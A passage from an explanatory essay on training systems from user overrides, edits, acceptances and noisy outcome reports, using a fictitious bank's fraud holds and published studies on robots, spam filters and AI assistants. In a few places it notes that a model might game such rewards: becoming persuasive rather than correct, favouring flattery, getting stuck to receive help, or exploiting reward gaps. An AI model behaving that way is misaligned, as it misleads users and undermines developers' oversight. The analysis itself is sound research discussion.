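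Using both losses gave the best summaries but barely improved emails when the edits were partial. As a safeguard, Misra and colleagues trained several models and used a simple rule to choose among them for each request. The rule usually picks the model whose responses have needed the least editing so far, but sometimes picks another. In its worst setting, this approach was 0.16 behind the best method, compared with 0.58 for copying and 0.87 for preference pairs.

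The simulated users edited only to satisfy their preferences. Real users also edit because they are in a hurry, have to follow a local rule or have misunderstood the response, and the experiments do not show how well the methods work with such edits.

Preference pairs help most when there are many possible answers. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hold a payment, the bank learns no more from the customer's preference for releasing it than from the label "genuine".

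### Rewarding accepted suggestions

A developer can also train the model to make suggestions that users accept. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of *a*, a rejected one costs *b*, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*. This is positive only if:

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Jain illustrates this with Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. With a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends partly on the size of the suggestion. Otherwise, an accepted closing bracket would get the same reward as an accepted function.

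Unlike Copilot's filter, this method changes the model that writes the suggestions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model generates suggestions with some randomness, and the software shows them to users.
2. The software records which ones users accept and works out the rewards.
3. Training makes suggestions with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.
4. Cursor releases the updated model and collects new responses.

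Cursor needs new responses because the method requires data from the model it is improving. Releasing an update and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jain described the process, and Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Few organisations could repeat the cycle so quickly.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but they do not show that the accepted code was better. Jain does not report how much of the accepted code programmers later changed or deleted.

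The method assumes that users accept suggestions because the suggestions are useful. But participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed most of the AI assistant's wrong advice as well as most of its correct advice. At those rates, Jain's illustrative rewards would average 0.68 for correct advice and 0.55 for wrong advice. Training on those rewards would give the assistant only a weak incentive to be right, and a stronger incentive to be persuasive if persuasion raised acceptance further.

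With this reward, the bank's system would earn 0.75 for a hold if the customer left the payment cancelled and lose 0.25 if the customer released it. Coached customers like Paul release their payments, so holding those payments would tend to lose reward. The system could then learn to stop warning the customers who most need warnings.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) is more optimistic about learning from users. It calls them the most faithful judges of whether a coding agent did what they wanted, and reports that models improved on five internal benchmarks after training on users' comments and behaviour, including a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one. But it also argues that any reward only approximates what people want, and that training widens the gap as models learn to exploit it.

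### Learning from people who take over a robot

People who supervise a robot can take control during a task and hand it back later. The log then shows both when they stepped in and what they did. HG-DAgger, a method from 2018, copies what they did:

1. The robot attempts the task while a person watches.
2. The person takes over when the robot behaves badly.
3. The software adds the person's actions to the training data.
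4. The developer retrains the robot to imitate them, and the cycle starts again.

These corrections cover situations that the robot gets into through its own mistakes and that an expert demonstrating the task might never encounter. But the robot can only become about as good as the person it copies.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision is right to step in, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment rather than avoid the situation. The RLIF method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a person takes over and 0 to every other step, so the robot learns to behave in ways that do not make people intervene.

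In one simulated task, a robotic hand had to turn a pen. The table below shows each method's scores with simulated supervisors of different skill levels, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Supervisor's skill | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40% | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10% | 29 | 64 | 28 |

RLIF's advantage was greatest with the least skilled supervisor. Its scores fell sharply when takeovers happened at random, which confirms that it learns from their timing. But the simulated supervisors usually took over when a separate estimate of value showed that their own action was clearly better than the robot's, so the simulation was designed to satisfy the method's main assumption. In a test with a human operator, a real robot learned to insert a peg with 100% success within six rounds of training, and to unfold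 a cloth with 95% success within seven.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 recorded steps in total. They tended to take over when the robot had gone a while without making progress. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not they stepped in.

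This is a problem for RLIF, because the action just before a takeover may be no worse than many earlier ones. Reinforcement learning can pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps, but it still penalizes the wrong action first. The study's results are also a problem for HG-DAgger, because people's corrections were worse than both a well-trained robot's actions and the actions people took when demonstrating a task from the start. Eight participants are too few to show how people intervene in general, but the results contradict both methods' assumptions.

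Teegavarapu and colleagues use the corrections as suggestions for the robot to explore. Their method adds a bonus to the actions people take after stepping in, and the bonus matters less as people step in less often. It keeps two estimates of how good each action is, one with the bonus and one without. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread back to the actions that led to the takeover, and the robot could learn to get stuck to receive help. The method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

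Other methods also give corrections only limited authority. *ESI* (2026) describes Sirius, a robot system that copies both the robot's own actions and people's interventions but weights them differently. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, which are so hard to control by hand that people's corrections can be hesitant or wrong. It learns to estimate the value of actions from experience of mixed quality, and those estimates determine what it learns.

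*BEE* (2026) learns how people would correct each movement and how consistent those corrections are. The robot must stay close to the human correction where people agree, but can deviate more where they vary. The method scored 91.2% on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. Like other methods that rely on agreement, it can learn mistakes that people share.

The distinction between noticing a mistake and correcting it also applies outside robotics. A planner who cuts a sales forecast from 100 loaves to 40 is right that 100 is too high if the shop sells 80. But a system that copied the planner would learn to predict 40, which is further from actual sales than its original forecast. It would do better to learn from the planner that its forecast was too high, and use the sales to work out by how much.

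### What each method assumes

| Method | What it assumes about overrides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Count overrides as an alarm | A high rate is a reason to investigate | Small samples cause false alarms, and a sensible threshold can lead to many overrides |
| Recalibrate scores or move the threshold | The fitted outcomes represent all relevant cases | Reports and released cases give the wrong average, and an old threshold no longer suits the new scores |
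| Use the user's answer as a label | The user's answer is correct, or its weight reflects how likely it is to be correct | The model copies workarounds, misunderstandings and its own unnoticed errors |
| Use an edit as a preference pair | The edited version is better than the original | Habitual edits count as improvements, and the better version can still become less likely |
| Reward acceptance | Users accept what is useful | The model makes easy or persuasive suggestions, or stops warning people who ignore warnings |
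| Copy a person's intervention | The person acts well after taking over | The system learns clumsy corrections and improves little beyond the person's skill |
| Penalise the step before an intervention | People step in because of the latest action | The penalty falls on the wrong step when people react to a longer lack of progress |

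## Errors in the outcomes that users report

The fictitious bank learns from its customers how released payments turned out, but customers failed to report 40 of the 100 scams and wrongly reported 6 genuine payments as scams. Based on these reports, the share of scams appears to be 16.5% instead of 25%. The bank can correct for such errors if it knows how often customers make them, but it cannot learn that from the reports alone.

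### How a report goes wrong

| Error | Example at the bank | Effect on the log |
|---|---|---|
| No report | A customer is too busy or embarrassed to tell the bank | A scam looks genuine |
| Report made too early | The bank asks Paul the next day, and he still believes the scammer | A scam looks genuine |
| Wrong cause credited | A courier loses a parcel, and the customer blames the seller | A genuine payment looks like a scam |
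| Memory that favours one's own choice | A year later, a customer remembers a fake investment as a reasonable risk | A scam looks genuine |
| Motive to misreport | A customer who regrets a purchase calls it a scam to get a refund | Depends on the motive |
| Result the customer cannot see | A donor never learns that a charity was fake | A scam looks genuine |

Most of these errors hide scams, so they make customers' decisions to release payments look better than they were.

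In 40 of the bank's 46 errors, the user reported nothing. In the log, a scam victim who says nothing looks the same as Ines, whose builder did the work. Balch and Veloso (2020), of J.P. Morgan's AI research group, warn against assuming that users who do not correct a label agree with it, since they may be busy, lazy or no longer using the system. Users of AI assistants rarely give ratings either. In a random sample of 400,000 conversation turns, *UXBench* (2026) found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare compared with signals from users' behaviour. It notes that rating a response does almost nothing to help users finish what they are doing.

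Users who do respond may be reacting to something other than the decision. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how developers repeatedly improved chat models in public use, reports this problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often ignored an early clarifying question and then gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so a model trained to predict ratings scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The predicted ratings also depended too much on how satisfied users had seemed earlier in the conversation. The developers therefore used the predicted ratings only to help rank responses, not as a direct reward.

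People tend to remember an option as better because they chose it, which psychologists call choice-supportive memory. Customers who overrode the bank might remember a doubtful payee too favorably, but we don't know how much this would distort their reports. The bank could find out by asking the same customers about the same payments after a month and again after a year, then comparing both answers with what investigators found.

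Refund rules can distort what customers report. If a bank refunds scam victims, a customer gains by calling a disappointing purchase a scam. If the bank refuses refunds to customers who released a payment despite its warning, those who were scammed have little reason to report the loss. Sculley and Cormack (2008) note in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* that some email users give maliciously inaccurate feedback.

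Even careful, honest users can't report failures they don't notice. For *AutoRefine* (2026), Shahidi, Poon and colleagues at Meta asked two teams of engineers to review an AI agent's attempts at 56 programming tasks. The engineers saw the code but not the tests. The agent's code had failed the tests in 36 of the tasks, but one team missed 33 of these failures and the other missed 32. The engineers spent only about five minutes on each task, but a customer checking a payee may spend less.

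### Ratings before and after the consequences

To measure what happens when people give feedback too early, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared two versions of a shopping chatbot. Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings that people give straight after a conversation, and one version learned from ratings of this kind. The other learned from ratings given in hindsight:

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about some products and decides whether to buy one.
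2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needs.
3. The simulated customer compares two conversations, knowing how each turned out.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the preferred answers.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

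| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 0 if the participant buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that does not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. On average, participants who used the first chatbot did worse than if they had bought nothing. A developer could not have learned this from these participants' first ratings, which were slightly higher than those for the better chatbot and did not correlate significantly with true utility.

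Participants lowered their ratings after learning that they had chosen badly, so people do not always defend their own choices. But these participants learned a plain fact within minutes, in an experiment, and a customer who slowly begins to doubt an investment may react differently. The training feedback came from a language model, so the study does not show how well a chatbot would learn from real customers' hindsight.

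The bank can wait for real outcomes instead of simulating them. It could ask Ines about her builder once the work is due, rather than when she presses "release". The bank will learn more slowly this way, and some customers will no longer answer.

### How accurately people recognise spam

Researchers can measure errors in people's reports only if they also have more reliable answers. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, had both for 80,476 emails from a public collection. Volunteers on the web had sorted the messages into spam and legitimate mail, and the organisers of a spam filter competition had labelled the same messages much more carefully.

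| | Spam | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer chose "spam" | 44,329 | 3,596 | 47,925 |
| Volunteer chose "legitimate" | 1,939 | 30,612 | 32,551 |
| Total | 46,268 | 34,208 | 80,476 |

The volunteers recognised 95.8% of the spam but also labelled 10.5% of the legitimate messages as spam. The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the volunteers put the share of spam at 59.6%, close to the organisers' 57.5%. They were sorting strangers' mail on request, and Cormack and Kołcz suggest that labels from a "report spam" button may contain more errors, because the system assumes that any message nobody reports is legitimate.

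Sculley and Cormack found in 2008 that errors in user feedback could harm or even break the best spam filters of the time. They modified the filters to tolerate uniform random errors, but users' actual errors remained a problem. A year later, Cormack and Kołcz disputed the claim that users' errors did more damage than random ones. They argued that errors in the labels used for scoring had distorted the earlier results.

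This distortion can be large, as their own results show. The best filter's apparent error rate was 6.8% when scored against a second set of volunteers' labels, 1.8% against the organisers' labels, and 0.85% against labels that combined the results of all the filters. The last figure may be too low, because the combined labels can repeat mistakes that the filters share.

The experiment also suggests that a model should not fit every report. One classifier had the highest error rate of the 17 filters, 5.4%, when its settings made it fit the training labels closely. The same classifier became the best filter when a different setting let it fit fewer of them.

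### Correcting the reported share

Two error rates also describe the bank's reports. Let *q* be the share of true scams that customers report and *f* the share of genuine payments that they wrongly report as scams. If *p* is the true share of scams and *r* the share of payments reported, then:

*r* = *qp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

The first term counts correct reports and the second counts false ones. Solving for *p* gives:

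*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*).

For the released payments, *q* = 60/100 = 0.60, *f* = 6/300 = 0.02 and *r* = 66/400 = 0.165. The corrected share is therefore:

(0.165 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.145 / 0.58 = 0.25.

*Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special case of this kind of noise. At the bank, customers would sometimes fail to report a scam but never report a genuine payment as one, so *f* would be zero. If the bank wrongly assumed this, it would divide 16.5% by 60% and get 27.5%.

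The correction requires *q* to be greater than *f*, and it becomes less precise as the two rates get closer. With 400 payments and known error rates, the corrected share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If customers reported only 10% of scams, the standard error would be about 12 points, making the estimate almost useless.

Both rates also depend on how long the bank waits for reports. Suppose that after one week customers have reported 30 of the 100 scams and 3 of the 300 genuine payments. The reported share is 8.25%, *q* is 0.30 and *f* is 0.01, so the formula still gives 25%. If the bank used the later rates of 0.60 and 0.02 with the first week's reports, it would get 11%.

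### Correcting the training loss

A corrected average is enough to recalibrate scores, but retraining needs a correction for each example. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to adjust a model's training loss so that it is right on average despite the errors. Let *L*₁ be the model's loss on a payment if the label is "scam" and *L*₀ its loss if the label is "genuine". In the bank's notation, the corrected losses are:

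- for a reported payment, [(1 − *f*)*L*₁ − (1 − *q*)*L*₀] / (*q* − *f*)
- for an unreported payment, [*qL*₀ − *fL*₁] / (*q* − *f*).

With the bank's rates, a reported payment has a loss of 1.69*L*₁ − 0.69*L*₀, and an unreported one has a loss of 1.03*L*₀ − 0.03*L*₁. Each report counts as more than one scam because it also represents scams that nobody reported. The negative weight on *L*₀ offsets those unreported scams, which otherwise enter the training data as genuine payments. Over all 66 reported and 334 unreported payments, the weights add up to 100 for *L*₁ and 300 for *L*₀, which are the true numbers of scams and genuine payments.

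The negative weights can make a model far too confident if it is flexible enough to memorise individual reports. As the model becomes more certain that a reported payment is a scam, *L*₀ grows without limit under the usual logarithmic loss. Because *L*₀ has a negative weight, the corrected loss keeps falling.

Natarajan and colleagues also show that a developer can instead train on the raw reports and correct the decision threshold. A payment with a scam probability of *p* leads to a report with probability *f* + (*q* − *f*)*p*. To hold payments with at least a 17% chance of being scams, the bank should therefore hold those with at least a 12% chance of a report. If it held only payments that were more likely than not to lead to a report, it would let through every payment with a scam probability below 83%.

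Both methods correct only reports on released payments, so the bank still has to estimate the scams among cancelled payments separately.

### Estimating the error rates

The bank observes only *r*, which is consistent with many combinations of *p*, *q* and *f*:

| True share of scams (*p*) | Scams reported (*q*) | Genuine payments reported (*f*) | Reported share (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 11.7% | 16.5% |
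| 16.5% | 100% | 0% | 16.5% |
| 25% | 60% | 2% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 31% | 2% | 16.5% |

More reports would give a more precise value of *r* but would not show which row is right. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know the error rates as the bottleneck in applying such corrections, and proposes a method that does not require them. Natarajan and colleagues assume in their theory that the rates are known, but in their experiments they tune the rates like other settings.

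The direct solution is for investigators to audit a random sample of released payments, as they did with the cancelled ones. The sample has to include payments that nobody reported. If investigators checked only the 66 complaints, they would find the six false ones but none of the 40 silent scams, and so could not estimate *q*.

Suppose investigators check 100 released payments and find 25 scams, 15 of which customers had reported. The estimate of *q* is 60%, but with only 25 scams its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 79%. If *f* is 2%, the corrected share of scams could be from 19% to 37%. For these 400 payments, the audit's direct estimate of 25% is a better choice, with an interval from about 17% to 33%. The error rates are more useful for later payments that investigators have not checked, as long as customers' reporting habits stay the same. A new refund rule could change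 those habits suddenly, so the bank needs to repeat the audit.

The bank can compare two models with fewer checks. Cormack and Kołcz compared spam filters using only the messages on which the filters disagreed, since the other messages could not show which filter was better. The person checking the messages only had to be independent and right more often than chance. This method ranks the filters but does not measure how often either one is wrong.

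### When errors vary from case to case

The corrections so far assume that customers are equally likely to report every scam, and equally likely to falsely report every genuine payment. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes that earlier work, including Natarajan and colleagues' correction, covers only errors of this kind. In practice, a customer soon notices that a new television has not arrived, but one who has made several payments to a fake investment firm may believe in it for years.

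Suppose customers report 56 of the 84 scams they released to new payees, but only 4 of the 16 they released to payees they had paid before. The table below uses the average rates of 60% and 2% for both groups.

| | Released | True scams | Scams reported | False reports | Scams after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | 240 | 84 | 56 | 3 | 93 |
| Earlier payee | 160 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
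| Total | 400 | 100 | 60 | 6 | 100 |

The corrected total is exactly right, but the figure for earlier payees is less than half the true number. A model retrained with these rates would underestimate the risk of payments to earlier payees. The bank might not notice, because its overall figure would still match the audit.

It could estimate separate rates for the two groups, but the audit of 100 payments would contain only about four scams involving earlier payees. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, instead train a model to predict error rates for each example. Their method is for reward models, which score an AI assistant's responses during training. Nearly everyone will reject a response that moves a meeting from the requested 10 am to 2 pm, but people may disagree about whether practical advice is better than sympathy. The method works as follows:

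1. A model predicts *q* and *f* for each example.
2. The software replaces each reported label *y* (1 or 0) with (*y* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*), which is the bank's correction applied to a single case.
3. It compares the examples and their corrected labels with a small set of examples whose labels are reliable, and adjusts the predicted rates until the two sets match as closely as possible.
4. It trains the reward model with the corrected loss, using each example's own rates.

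Pan and colleagues prove that this loss is right on average if the predicted rates are right. They also note that the noisy labels alone are generally not enough to work out error rates that vary, so they need the reliable examples. At the bank, those examples would have to include enough investment scams. Otherwise the model would have to estimate how often customers report investment scams from how often they report other scams.

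Some methods need no checked examples. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks at which parts of an image classifier each training example would change, and flags an image if this pattern fits another label better than its own. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the number of images flagged was only 54–96% of the true number of wrong labels. The method is therefore better at finding labels to correct than at counting errors. It also depends on the image containing the right answer, as a photograph of a cat does even if someone has labelled it "dog". The bank's records, however, may contain nothing that distinguishes a silent scam from a genuine payment.

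### Dropping labels that a model cannot explain

Developers who do not know the error rates can try to remove doubtful labels instead. AutoRefine, which Shahidi and colleagues built at Meta, does this for an AI judge that reviews code changes. Many changes have no tests, so the system learns from what happened to them. It counts changes merged into the company's code as passes and abandoned changes as failures. Failure labels can be misleading, because a team may abandon good code that duplicates other work, and a clean-up program closes changes left inactive for too long.

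The system improves the judge's written instructions and leaves the underlying model alone:

1. A teacher model reads everything the judge will see, plus the outcome. It keeps the label and explains it, corrects it, or drops the example if it cannot explain the outcome.
2. The judge assesses the remaining changes.
3. Another model compares the judge's reasoning with the labels and the teacher's explanations, then proposes new instructions. It has to pair every new reason to fail a change with a reason to pass one.
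4. The cycle repeats up to five times, and the system chooses the instructions that work best on a separate set of changes.

Shahidi and colleagues first tested the cycle without the teacher, using reliable labels from software tests. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. On 85 new tasks, calibration raised π from 0.36 to 0.60.

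About a quarter of the labels in two sets of changes were deliberately reversed to test the teacher. The first set came from an agent that makes code run faster, and the mistakes in it were often visible in the code. In the second set, only hidden tests revealed the failures.

| | Visible mistakes | Hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 185 | 127 |
| Wrong labels at the start | 24.9% | 25.2% |
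| Passes mislabelled as failures: dropped | 13 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Correctly labelled failures: dropped | 16 of 73 | 20 of 27 |
| Failures mislabelled as passes: kept | 19 of 22 | 10 of 11 |
| Wrong labels at the end | 20.4% | 14.0% |

In the first set, the teacher dropped wrong failure labels at more than twice the rate of correct failure labels. Randomly dropping the same numbers of pass and failure labels as the teacher did would have left 24.9% of the labels wrong, so the teacher did modestly better than chance.

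The fall to 14% in the second set is less meaningful than it looks. Dropping every failure label would have had the same effect, because the teacher removed correct failure labels almost as readily as wrong ones. Only 7 correctly labelled failures remained, compared with 10 failures labelled as passes, so a judge trained on these examples would be given more failures marked as good code than as bad.

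The teacher kept most failures mislabelled as passes in both sets. Shahidi and colleagues wrote its instructions to protect good changes from rejection, and say developers with other priorities can alter the instructions. But different instructions might not help much in the second set, because the code showed little sign of the failures.

They also ran the teacher on 512 changes with their original labels. It dropped 60% of those abandoned after a review, 32% of those abandoned as drafts and 5.5% of those merged. Where reviewers had written down why a change was abandoned after review, they cited a visible problem in 13 of the 19 changes that the teacher kept and in 14 of the 38 that it dropped. The teacher was therefore removing many misleading labels, but also some useful ones.

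After the judge was calibrated on the agent's changes, agreement on 17 new changes rose from 0.16 to 0.51. The judge passed all 8 merged changes, up from 6, but rejected only 5 of the 9 abandoned ones, up from 4. On 16 changes from older versions of the workflow, agreement fell from 0.50 to −0.02. These samples are very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain on the 17 new changes runs from 0.00 to 0.74.

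A teacher like this would probably help the bank very little. It might remove some of the six false reports, but most of the 40 unreported scams would look like ordinary payments, so it would leave them labeled as genuine.

### Corrections in conversations with AI assistants

People who use AI assistants often report a bad result during the conversation, by correcting a mistake or asking again. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, but that the feedback was hard to learn from. Training on it improved a model's results on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder benchmark. When a strong model used the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer, the rewrite was not necessarily better than an answer the strong model wrote from scratch.

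Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) are more optimistic in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in 2,000 answers and tested how well two models could improve them with and without simulated feedback. They then repeated the test with 1,000 answers that real users had criticised. A third model judged whether each new answer dealt with the problem.

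| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The results for real feedback are less certain. The third model's judgments agreed only weakly with human judgments of 63 answers. It also judged whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint, even if the user was wrong. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because feedback can help repair one answer without being good training data for others.

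Much of the feedback also expressed personal preferences. In one example, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. The first recipe was not wrong, and changing it for everyone would be a mistake. A language model classified only 48% of the real feedback as applying to all users who might ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications.

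Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges can miss the benefit of feedback. They selected the planted errors that the larger model had fixed only with feedback, and asked a judge to compare the two new answers without telling it about the error. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 55% of cases. A developer who uses a language model to audit users' reports should therefore have people check a random sample of its verdicts, including those where the model found nothing wrong.

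## Unequal weight for outcomes that favour the override

Error rates like the bank's are relevant to a proposal that outcomes favouring an override should change the system by a different amount from outcomes that count against it. Suppose a scam report after a release makes the fictitious bank more suspicious of similar payments, and a release without a complaint makes it less suspicious. Under the proposal, the decrease in suspicion would usually be smaller than the increase.

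Each piece of evidence shifts the log-odds of a claim by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so good and bad outcomes should get equal weight only if a good outcome supports the override exactly as strongly as a bad one counts against it. This depends on how often good outcomes follow wrong overrides and bad outcomes follow correct ones, which a developer can measure.

### Why a favourable outcome may be weaker evidence

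People who override a system have a stake in having been right. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues asked 20 people to choose repeatedly between two symbols that won or lost points, and showed them the results for both symbols each time. Participants learned more from results that suggested they had chosen well (the chosen symbol won or the rejected one lost) than from results that suggested they had chosen badly.

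A simple calculation shows how much this can distort a belief. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and after each result people move their estimate of a symbol's value 15% of the way towards a win but only 5% of the way towards a loss. If the symbol wins half the time, its true average value is 0, but their estimate settles around 0.5, as if the symbol won 75% of the time.

The bias seems to depend on having made the choice. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Chambon and colleagues, which found the bias when participants chose for themselves but not when they had to copy a computer's choices. This suggests that people may judge their overrides more generously than recommendations they had to follow. But these experiments measured what people learned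 from a game, not what they told an organisation. Liang and colleagues' shoppers readily lowered their ratings after learning that they had bought the wrong product, so this bias alone is a weak reason to discount users' reports.

The same stake can make an unfavourable report more credible. A customer who reports a scam after releasing the payment is admitting a mistake, which few people do without a reason, although a refund would be one.

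A stronger reason for unequal weights is that the log counts silence as an outcome that favours the override. Its favourable outcomes therefore include every scam victim who says nothing, while an unfavourable outcome is recorded only if someone acts.

The user's own effort can also make an override succeed. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, give the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously, and gives those customers better service. Suppose good service raises the chance of a generous tip from 40% to 60% for every customer, and his guesses are no better than chance. He will still see 60% of his favoured customers tip generously and only 40% of the others, which seems to confirm his judgment.

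The waiter could test himself by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. But if his guesses are accurate, the test will lose him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would accept such losses in order to learn, even if they understood the problem. In their 1978 model, such effects and missing feedback on rejected options together sustained confidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

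A user's effort after an override changes the value of both good and bad outcomes as evidence. Suppose a planner raises a sales forecast and then moves the product to a better shelf. The override was right if the product would have sold well in its usual place. The figures below are invented.

| | Sells well if the planner is right | Sells well if the planner is wrong | Ratio for good sales | Ratio for poor sales |
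|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual shelf | 80% | 30% | 2.7 in favour | 3.5 against |
| Better shelf | 95% | 75% | 1.3 in favour | 5 against |

When a product gets a better shelf, good sales are only weak evidence that the forecast was right, but poor sales are stronger evidence that it was wrong, because the product failed despite the help. A developer should therefore record what the user did after overriding, as well as the outcome.

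Whether to discount the success depends on what the developer wants to know. If planners always move products to a better shelf when they raise the forecasts, the good sales are a real benefit of letting them override. If the software starts raising the forecasts itself and nobody moves the products, that benefit disappears. A retailer could measure how much the better shelf contributes by choosing at random which of these products get one, at the risk of losing some sales.

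Effort matters less at the bank, because Ines can't make a fraudster into a real builder however hard she works. But if she chases a slow builder until he finishes the job, her effort might prevent a false report.

### Weights for a released payment

The bank's audit found that customers report 60% of the scams they release and wrongly report 2% of the genuine payments. The likelihood ratios are therefore:

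- scam report: 0.60 / 0.02 = 30 in favour of a scam
- no report: (1 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.98 / 0.40 = 2.45 in favour of a genuine payment.

Of the released payments, 25% are scams, so the odds of a scam before any report are 1 to 3. A report multiplies these odds by 30, which makes them 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If there is no report, the initial odds are divided by 2.45, which makes them 1 to 7.35, a probability of 12%. The counts match these probabilities, as 60 of the 66 reported payments and 40 of the 334 unreported ones are scams.

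In natural logarithms, a report moves the log-odds by 3.4 and silence moves them by 0.9, so a report should count almost four times as much as silence. The bank should not also apply the likelihood ratio for the release itself, because the 25% starting point already accounts for the customer's decision. Before that decision, 58% of the held payments were scams.

Giving each favourable outcome less weight does not tilt the overall result against customers who override, because there are many more favourable outcomes. Each report raises the estimated chance of a scam by about 66 percentage points, and each silence lowers it by about 13. With 66 reports and 334 silences, the increases and decreases each total about 43.5 payments, so they cancel out. If the bank gave both outcomes the same weight, its estimate of the total number of scams would generally be wrong.

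### Training on probabilities instead of yes or no

The bank can use these probabilities as weights, just as it could enter a release in the training data twice, once under each answer. The result is a soft label, which states how likely each answer is instead of picking one. For a payment with soft label *t*, training minimises:

−[*t* log *p* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the model's estimated chance of a scam. The expression is smallest when *p* equals *t*. A reported payment enters the training data as 91% scam and 9% genuine, and an unreported one as 12% scam and 88% genuine.

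Suppose the model gives an unreported payment a 1% chance of being a scam. With the yes-or-no label "genuine", the loss is 0.01, and training pushes the estimate closer to zero. With the soft label, the loss is 0.56 at an estimate of 1% and 0.37 at 12%, so training raises the estimate. The soft-label loss has no negative weights, unlike Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss, so a model cannot keep reducing it by becoming more certain.

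The starting probability has to fit the payment, however. Among released payments, 35% of those to new payees were scams, compared with 10% of those to payees the customer had paid before. If the same reporting rates apply to both groups, the soft labels should be:

| | Before any report | After a report | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | 35% | 94% | 18% |
| Earlier payee | 10% | 77% | 4% |

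If the bank used 91% and 12% for everyone, the labels would average 30% for new payees and 18% for earlier ones. The overall total would still be right, but the model would underestimate the difference between the two groups. The bank could avoid this by starting from the model's current estimate for each payment, updating it with the report or lack of one, retraining, and repeating until the estimates settle. It would still need audited cases to check the result, since the error rates may also differ between groups.

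### When the difference shrinks or reverses

The right discount for favourable outcomes varies, because the ratios depend on what customers gain by reporting. Suppose the bank starts refunding scam victims, and customers then report 20% of genuine payments as scams while still reporting 60% of actual scams. The ratio for a report falls from 30 to 3, and the 400 released payments produce 60 true reports and 60 false ones.

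Refunds might also persuade more victims to come forward. The table shows what happens if they report 95% of scams instead of 60%.

| Scams reported | Genuine payments reported | Ratio for a report | Ratio for silence | Chance of a scam after a report | Chance of a scam after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 2.45 | 91% | 12% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 16 | 61% | 2% |

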